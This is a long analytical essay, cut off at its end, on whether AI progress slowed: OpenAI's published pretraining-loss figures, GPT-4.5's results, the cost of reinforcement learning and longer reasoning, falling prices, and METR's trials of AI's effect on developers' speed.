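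Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much the training text matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while better models and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If better text supplied most of the gains, a shortage of it could have slowed progress in pretraining.

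The experiment differed greatly from Orion's training, however. It used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per model, about a two-millionth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. They also think the new training methods were valuable mainly because they made enormous runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show. And they did not test synthetic text, meaning text written by models, which companies now use widely.

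Other explanations involved problems with the training runs themselves. Reuters noted that hardware can fail during a large run and that researchers may wait months to learn how good the model is. In a recorded conversation in April 2025, members of OpenAI's Orion team recalled that a rare bug in a standard piece of software had disrupted the run until someone traced it, well into training. Such a bug can waste months, but it isn't evidence about whether larger models are worth building.

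SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, argued in December 2024 that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, which it never released, and that the model was as good as the scaling laws predicted. By SemiAnalysis's account, Opus was expensive to run, so Anthropic used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sold that instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the following month that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is unclear whether he also meant the improved version of October 2024. If he did, SemiAnalysis was wrong about what Anthropic did with Opus, though it could still have been right about how good Opus was.

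### What became of Orion

Altman announced in February 2025 that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without written-out reasoning. The team had worked on it for about two years, aiming for the equivalent of ten times GPT-4's compute through a combination of efficiency gains and extra chips. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, took each 0.5 increase in the version number to mean roughly ten times the pretraining compute. By that measure, GPT-4.5 was half as big a step as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which had taken about a hundredfold increase in compute.

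OpenAI's launch figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o on every test. It answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4o or a small reasoning model, as one would expect from a larger model. But the reasoning model easily beat it on problems that take several steps. GPT-4.5 improved only modestly on software repairs, which fits what Bloomberg and The Information had reported about coding. It also falls between GPT-4o and o1 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers in July 2025, less than five months after launch.

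If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models, it would have led the index by a wide margin, and people might not have claimed that pretraining had stalled. By the time it came out, a cheaper method was already producing better results. That made it a poor product, but the comparison with GPT-4o shows that a larger pretraining run still produced a better model.

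### OpenAI's measurements

Outsiders had no direct measure of OpenAI's pretraining until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the log-perplexity of the base models behind 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward. All the figures come from one test set, which *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training. Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the public internet.

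Perplexity, the exponential of log-perplexity, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 2.48 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.48 equally likely tokens. The last column below gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next.

| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
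|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 40.6% |
| The model behind OpenAI's mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | 2.14 | 46.8% |

The figures with three decimals come from Anthropic's analysis of the same data, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, still scored close to GPT-4. Scores began to improve with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, and later models scored below 0.8.

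Differences of a few hundredths compound over many tokens, just as errors do on the 100-step task. Over 100 tokens of code, the model at 0.76 gives the true text about three million times (e^15) the probability that GPT-4 does. GPT-4.5 gives it about 30 times GPT-4's probability, and o3's base model only about twice.

Being three million times better at guessing a page of code does not make a model three million times more useful, but OpenAI argues that new abilities appear as log-perplexity falls. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and they began to produce major results only with the model at about 0.76. OpenAI expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. But post-training was improving over the same period, so the mathematical results can't all be credited to lower log-perplexity.

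The table also allows a rough check of whether GPT-4.5 followed the scaling laws. It scored 0.034 below GPT-4 with about ten times the compute. If that tenfold increase removed 11% of the reducible error, GPT-4 had about 0.31 of reducible error and the floor is near 0.60, which is plausible. With the steeper exponent from Hoffmann and colleagues, the floor would have to be near 0.80, but OpenAI's later models have already scored below that. So GPT-4.5 either improved less than the steeper law predicts or followed a shallower one. The check is crude because the exponents come from other kinds of text, but it shows how a run could follow one published law and still fall far short of the improvement a company expected from another.

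### METR's two lines

Cotra and colleagues, writing for METR, fitted two joined lines to the data. On their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased model.

The slope of the early line depends heavily on GPT-3.5, which is the first point and by far the worst. Points at the ends of a line have the most influence on its slope. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The early line falls by 0.022 a year, or about 0.07 in total from late 2022 to February 2026, so that single step is as large as the whole early trend.

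The pace after GPT-4 depends on whether it is measured to o3 or to GPT-4.5. From GPT-4 to o3, the figure fell by 0.008 in just over two years, or about 0.004 a year. That fall is uncertain because OpenAI gives GPT-4's score only as about 0.91. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the figure fell by about 0.017 a year. The best base model therefore kept improving slowly until February 2025, while the base models behind most of OpenAI's products hardly changed until 2026.

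"Seven times faster" therefore compares 2026 with an average of one good year and three poor ones. Compared with o3's pace, the acceleration would be nearly 40-fold, but a ratio means little when the lower figure is close to zero. The last period of rapid progress, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, is a more useful comparison, but its pace depends on which release date is used for GPT-3.5. Developers got access in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, which gives a fall of 0.08 a year, about half the 2026 pace. If GPT-3.5 is instead dated from the launch of ChatGPT, less than four months before GPT-4, progress was faster then than in 2026.

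Release dates can distort METR's second line too. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If the base model at the start of the line had been released eight months after its training ended, and the one at the end only two months after, the nine months between their releases would represent 15 months of work. The fall would then be about 0.09 a year instead of 0.156.

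### Could the measurements be misleading?

After GPT-4, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The newer one has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average error per token is higher even if the model is just as good.

For example, suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4's average error is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the file to 970 tokens, GPT-4o's average of 0.904 gives a total of 877. That is 3.6% lower than GPT-4's total, although the two averages are almost the same. Unless OpenAI has already corrected for the change in tokenizer, doing so could turn a standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o into a modest improvement. If GPT-4o and the later models all use the newer tokenizer, the correction would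 not explain why the figures were flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or why they fell in 2026.

OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but this has little effect on the differences between models, because they all predict the same code and an unusually hard file raises all their scores together. A bigger problem is that all the code comes from one company. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, its models would have improved faster on this test than on novels or legal contracts. Coding is one of the skills that companies most want to improve, so a larger share of code quite likely accounts for part of the fall in scores.

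Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. As a partial check, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2, on the same test with the same tokenizer, with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because another company's model also scored well below 0.9 on this code, the low scores are less likely to come from a quirk of OpenAI's training. But one model from 2026 can't confirm that the curve was flat before then, and Microsoft works closely with OpenAI, so its check isn't fully independent.

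The chart's most serious limitation is that it plots error against dates. Scaling laws relate error to compute, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. A flat line means something very different if OpenAI used ten times more compute for each model than if it used the same amount or less. GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, and the simplest explanation is that they share a base model. If so, part of the flat stretch reflects a single pretraining run. And if GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold for far less than GPT-4, was also much cheaper to train, matching GPT-4's error was real progress that the chart can't show.

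IT之家 reports, citing Anthropic, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. That limit is only about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, yet the newer models are vastly more capable. Pretraining runs grew much less than people in 2023 expected, so a small fall in error is weak evidence about what much larger runs would have achieved.

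### What pretraining error leaves out

Anthropic published its own pretraining curve on 4 December 2026, which also shows error falling over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining error an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The two companies' error levels can't be compared directly because, as OpenAI concedes in the list reproduced by Mint, each developer uses its own test set and mixture of training data.

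The clearest example comes from OpenAI's models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's own scale, the gap is about 18 points. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored about ten points lower. GPT-5.5 had about the same pretraining error as GPT-4.5 but scored 21 points higher than GPT-4.5.

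OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree to limit how low pretraining error can go until their safety methods catch up. According to IT之家, Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

Pretraining error also barely changed at Anthropic across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved version of October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the models' scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. This period includes the months when Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis gave opposite accounts of Claude 3.5 Opus. The gains came after pretraining, where a larger model's output could have helped. That fits SemiAnalysis's account but doesn't confirm it, because better reinforcement learning would have produced the same pattern.

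Pretraining still matters. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever useful reasoning a model already produces, so it should achieve more with a better base model. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training makes that knowledge accessible. If he is right, a company can neglect pretraining for a couple of years and still make rapid progress, but probably not indefinitely.

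### Why error began to fall again

In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous forum user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require a new source of speed. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Around March 2026, it finished a base model called Spud, which Greg Brockman, the company's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then used computing power it had previously been unable to use, and the base model of GPT-6.2 followed within five or six months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it.

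The timing fits, since Spud arrived about when METR's line bends. "Failed" is a little strong, because GPT-4.5 was a larger run and did lower the error. Until 2026, OpenAI seems to have lacked a larger base model that it could afford to build everything else on.

OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, it attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI was arguing for safety limits on the grounds that AI might soon speed up its own development, so it had some reason to play up automation. That makes its modest estimate of automation's role fairly believable.

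If most of the fall was catching up, 0.156 a year is a bad basis for a forecast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the whole period from GPT-4's release to November 2026. That is half the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when GPT-3.5 is dated from March 2022. If this explanation is right, pretraining returned in 2026 to roughly where a slower but steady trend would have put it. If AI is now doing a growing share of the research, the recent pace could continue or increase. Nine months of data can't distinguish between these explanations, but another year should, because gains from catching up will run out.

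### Who was right in 2024

The reporters were right about the models. OpenAI's chart shows that Orion lowered the error by 0.034, less than half the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. After releasing Orion, the company went back to base models hardly better than GPT-4's for the rest of 2025. Sutskever's word "plateaued" fairly describes what OpenAI put into its products between 2023 and 2025. Raschka reads the same chart as proof that pretraining was not plateauing, and he is right about 2026 but not about the earlier years.

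The people who concluded that pretraining had hit a wall were wrong. OpenAI's models went below a log-perplexity of 0.8 within two years of the Orion stories, so 0.9 was not close to any floor. Running out of data can't have been a permanent barrier either, though a temporary shortage may well have contributed to the delay. Altman's claim that "there is no wall" has turned out to be true, but anyone who took it to mean OpenAI's pretraining was going well would have been misled for more than a year.

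The worst forecasting mistake was to assume that AI would stop improving if pretraining did. OpenAI released o1-preview two months before the Orion stories and announced o3 a month after them. An investor or official who accepted every fact in those stories and expected little progress in 2025 would have been badly wrong.

It is still unclear whether each tenfold increase in pretraining compute brings less improvement than it used to. The fall in 2026 could have come from much larger runs, better methods or both. OpenAI could largely answer this question by publishing the training compute for the same 13 models.

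## What each gain in capability costs

Outsiders know far more about what AI companies spend than about the compute behind any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

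These figures support the strongest version of the claim that AI is slowing. The best ECI score has risen by around 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, but the leading companies have had to spend three or four times as much each year to keep that up. If this steady rise depends on exponential growth in spending, it will slow once spending stops growing that fast, and that can't be very far off. If OpenAI kept tripling its compute budget, it would need about $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the whole industry's current capital spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

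### Training, experiments and answers

Much of this money pays for answering customers' questions, and their fees cover some of it, so total spending overstates the cost of making a better model.

People most often quote the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest run in that estimate was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 25 times the usual figure for GPT-4. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4, so compute grew about fourfold a year between the two models.

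Experiments cost much more than final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic text and basic research. The split is approximate because Epoch AI took the totals from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself. Still, dividing a model's improvement by the compute in its final run leaves out most of the cost of learning how to build it. A rival that knows which methods worked can skip many of the experiments, which is one reason capabilities get cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached them.

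The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for computing every time the model answers. A $500 million training run adds half a cent to the cost of each answer if the model gives 100 billion of them, and a twentieth of a cent if it gives a trillion. If an answer takes 20 cents of computing, that cost does not fall as the number of customers grows.

### What longer reasoning buys

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against inference compute. The score climbed from about 20% to about 80% as compute rose a hundredfold, and on a logarithmic scale the points lay close to a straight line. Within that range:

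score ≈ 20% + 30 points × log₁₀(compute / starting compute)

If a score of 20% costs one cent a question, a score of 50% costs ten cents and a score of 80% costs a dollar. Going from 20% to 50% therefore adds nine cents a question, while going from 50% to 80% adds 90 cents.

The line has to flatten near 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence of good reasoning, because brute force can produce one too. A program with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and a 63% chance in a hundred. Toby Ord, who wrote the article, guesses that o1 did better than brute force but says OpenAI's data don't show by how much.

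OpenAI increased inference compute much further in December 2024 with the preview version of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives its results on 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

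The larger budget halved the error rate, but the extra $453,000 bought only about 12 more solved puzzles, at about $38,000 each. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Quoted prices for this run differ tenfold because OpenAI had not put o3 on sale and ARC Prize had to guess what it would charge. The first estimate for the larger budget was about $3,000 a puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that ARC Prize raised this to perhaps $30,000, based on the price of o1-pro. The current estimate of $4,560 is based on the price of o3-pro. The ratio between the two budgets is about 172 to 1 whichever price is used.

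The price of a good score then fell sharply. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 60.8% for 50 cents a puzzle in ARC Prize's table. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% at a cost that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls "negligible". Even at $5 a puzzle, the cost would have fallen 900-fold in the 19 months since the 2024 preview. Some of the fall probably reflects familiarity with the test, but the preview had a similar advantage because OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles.

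More reasoning can even lower the total cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, which cost less because the model needed fewer moves. With software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $18,817.

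### Ord's estimates

Reasoning models have extra training and also write more. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then read off what it would score with the same number of tokens as the older one. He attributed any advantage at that length to training and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

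| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. The 2025 study *The Price of Progress* links about half the progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending on running the models.

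Ord's division is a little artificial, because the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. Training made the longer reasoning worth paying for. His figures are better read as showing that most of the cost is incurred each time the model answers.

OpenAI's o1 launch also included a chart of scores against reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in that compute raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, a slope roughly half that of the inference chart. Ord concludes from this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. In general, multiplying reinforcement learning compute by n improves the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √n.

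Two later comparisons fit the rule. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens, as the rule predicts (√10 ≈ 3.2). GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. But the second comparison is weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

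If the rule is right, reinforcement learning took little compute for the gains it produced only because companies had done so little of it. The table's assumed starting point for reinforcement learning is 1% of pretraining compute.

| Reinforcement learning (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
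| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Each row brings the same improvement, equal to that from about three times as much reasoning per answer. The first step increases training compute by 9%, and the last multiplies it by nearly ten. Grok 4 appeared to have reached the middle row in July 2025, based on a chart from xAI, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4's 200,000 chips, that would require 200 billion.

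### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning improves results largely through longer output, but argues that the 10,000-fold figure is uncertain. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one published experiment, far smaller than o1's training, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If the slope on OpenAI's chart doubled, multiplying reinforcement learning compute would help as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor, and the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold.

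Epoch AI also objects that high prices don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

Epoch AI raises the same objection to Ord's December 2025 article *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which estimates what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. Using a METR chart, he put the cost of skilled people at $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, but costs rose steeply near the limit of each model's abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks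 and $120 on two-hour tasks. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, so each attempt cost $525 and had an even chance of failing. A person would cost $180 for the same task.

Ord warned that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models and that the true costs could be several times lower. He described the evidence for rising hourly costs as moderate.

A model may cost more per task because its tasks are longer, even if it is no less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that people also cost more when they do longer jobs. If one model does a one-hour task for $5 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $40, the bill has risen eightfold but is still about 4% of the human cost at $120 an hour. This kind of progress can continue without making AI more expensive than human labor. Redwood suspects that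 most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its charts use invented data. Settling the matter would require tracking whether costs are growing faster than time horizons.

### Was the acceleration temporary?

Ord's estimates suggest that the acceleration since 2024 could be a one-off. Companies had spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning, so they could scale it up many times over at little cost, and they got several years' worth of gains in quick succession. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, each further step costs several times the whole training budget, and progress should slow.

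In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps "another jump or two" from cheap scaling, but he gave no date. At the growth rate Epoch AI had cited that year, tenfold every four months, a company whose reinforcement learning compute was a tenth of its pretraining compute in November 2025 would have equaled it in March 2026 and reached ten times it by July. By this rough estimate, progress should have slowed in the second half of 2026, unless gains came from another source.

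AI capability progress did not slow. After a flat summer, the best ECI score rose by about 11 points by mid-November, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for task length is shorter than its earlier ones.

Some of the newest gains did not come from longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks while using a third of the tokens. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra, so the cost per task was about the same. The two models tied at 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Astra cost more to run there because its higher price outweighed the saving in tokens.

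These results count against a general slowdown in 2026, but they don't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning. He assumed that pretraining had stalled, and figures OpenAI published in November show that it had started improving again. Spending also rose steeply. Cheap scaling of reinforcement learning may have ended when Ord predicted, just as a better base model became the source of further gains. Outsiders can't check this because no leading company publishes how much reinforcement learning its models receive.

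### What has become cheaper

The best evidence against the cost argument is how fast the price of any fixed level of ability falls. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had been falling by a factor of 40 a year. Epoch AI has since cautioned that this study did not account for the extra tokens that reasoning models write, and in February 2026 it roughly estimated the decline at a factor of five to ten a year. Even that may overstate the decline, because small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in use.

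If the price falls fivefold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it will cost $2,000 two years later. A high launch price therefore delays wide use of a new ability more than it prevents it.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found almost no downward trend in the price of flagship models, although token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020 and the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years. Flagship prices stayed high because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others. Someone who always wants the best model may therefore never see a saving, even though last year's ability gets much cheaper each year.

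Training is getting more efficient too. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty interval of five to fourteen months. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this means effective training compute grows about 14-fold a year.

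If training budgets stopped growing, the threefold gain from efficiency would remain. On a logarithmic scale, that gain makes up about two fifths of the total, so progress would slow a great deal but not stop. This is a rough guess and probably too optimistic, since researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

The rising cost of each gain matters even if budgets keep growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of that supply at the end of 2025. If a company started at 12% and grew fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, it would use about half of all AI compute after three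 years. Growth at the present pace therefore requires either a much faster build-out of chips and data centres or a few companies crowding out everyone else.

### From o1 to o3

The step from o1 to o3 shows how much the verdict depends on which measure of compute or price one uses. In Epoch AI's data, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 four months later, a gain of 4.4 points. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude. The table's figures are based on interpreting this as ten times the reinforcement learning, and on Ord's illustration in which total training compute rose from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining run. The prices are OpenAI's launch prices per million output tokens, $60 for o1 and $40 for o3.

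| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Gain per year | 13.4 points |
| Gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | 4.4 points |
| Gain per tenfold increase in total training compute | About 120 points |
| Cost of matching o1's score | Down by nearly four fifths |
| Cost of an answer with ten times the reasoning | Up nearly sevenfold |

o3's gain was almost exactly on the trend of 14 points a year. The gain was small per unit of reinforcement learning compared with what pretraining had delivered, since GPT-4.5 had gained about 11 points on GPT-4 from roughly ten times the effective pretraining. Per unit of total training compute, however, o3's gain was very large. o3 could match o1's results for about a fifth of the price, because it needed a third of the tokens and each token cost a third less, but getting the best results from o3 might have cost far more per answer than before.

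The 120-point figure is the most misleading one to extrapolate. If a company took the same step once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, it would gain the same 4.4 points but need 5.5 times the total training compute, so the return would drop to about six points per tenfold increase in compute.

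## Whether higher scores mean more useful work

The value of an extra ECI point depends on what it lets people do. Wilkins quoted Gary Marcus as saying that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. Marcus had no survey to support this, but a benchmark chart can't refute it, since he had already granted that scores were rising.

In June 2026 the technology critic Ed Zitron published an essay, "AI Is Slowing Down", which The Context's *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* summarises. Zitron calculates that the data centres now planned will pay for themselves only if AI services earn over $2 trillion a year by 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic, which take 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, were on track for about $60 billion in combined revenue in 2026. Some customers were already cutting back. Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter and capped each employee at $1,500 a month.

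Zitron thinks revenue growth is slowing, and he sets aside the question of how good the models are. We can learn less about usefulness from his evidence than his title suggests. Employees who spend a year's budget in three months evidently want the tool, though their employer may not be getting its money's worth. Most employers would struggle to tell, because only 26% of companies in a KPMG survey had a comprehensive view of what AI was costing them. Revenue also depends on prices. If the price of some ability falls to a fifth in a year, customers can use twice as much of it and pay 60% less.

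### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

If scores are rising faster than usefulness, there are three likely reasons. Developers may train models to do well on the tests, so that scores overstate ability. Models may have the ability the tests measure but fail on messy work, where instructions are vague and there is no answer key. Or models may be able to do the work, but organisations may be slow to use them.

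| Explanation | New problems with checkable answers | Real jobs given to keen, well-funded users | Ordinary organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training towards the tests | Scores drop sharply | Little gain | Little gain |
| Ability that fails on messy work | Scores hold up | Gains on tidy jobs | Gains on tidy jobs |
| Slow adoption | Scores hold up | Large gains | Little gain so far |

The middle column is the most informative, because keen users with money to spend have no reason to limit their use of AI. It is also the hardest to fill in, because someone has to judge whether a real job was done well.

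### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up the work of 16 experienced programmers on open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually made them 19% slower (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

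The tools in that trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown it found applies to early 2025. METR (2025) thought the more robust lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. This weakens both Marcus's remark and the industry's testimonials, because a company's impression that this year's model is no more useful is the same kind of evidence as a programmer's impression that AI saved them an hour.

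METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Participants in the first trial had taken 19% more time with AI, so the returning developers' result is a large change in under a year, but both new intervals include the possibility of no effect.

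METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal because many developers had become so attached to AI that they kept tasks out of the trial rather than risk having to do them without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her a quarter of her time, but if she leaves those five tasks out, the trial will find no saving.

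METR therefore thinks the true speed-up could be much higher than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis posted on a forum, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. One of its calculations, which uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large speed-ups, gives 20%. That is small compared with the growth in time horizon from minutes to hours.

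No comparable trial covers the models of late 2026. Much larger claims come from inside the companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures measure different things, and the 2025 trial is a reason not to take the employees' 12-fold estimate at face value.

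### What agents finish inside OpenAI

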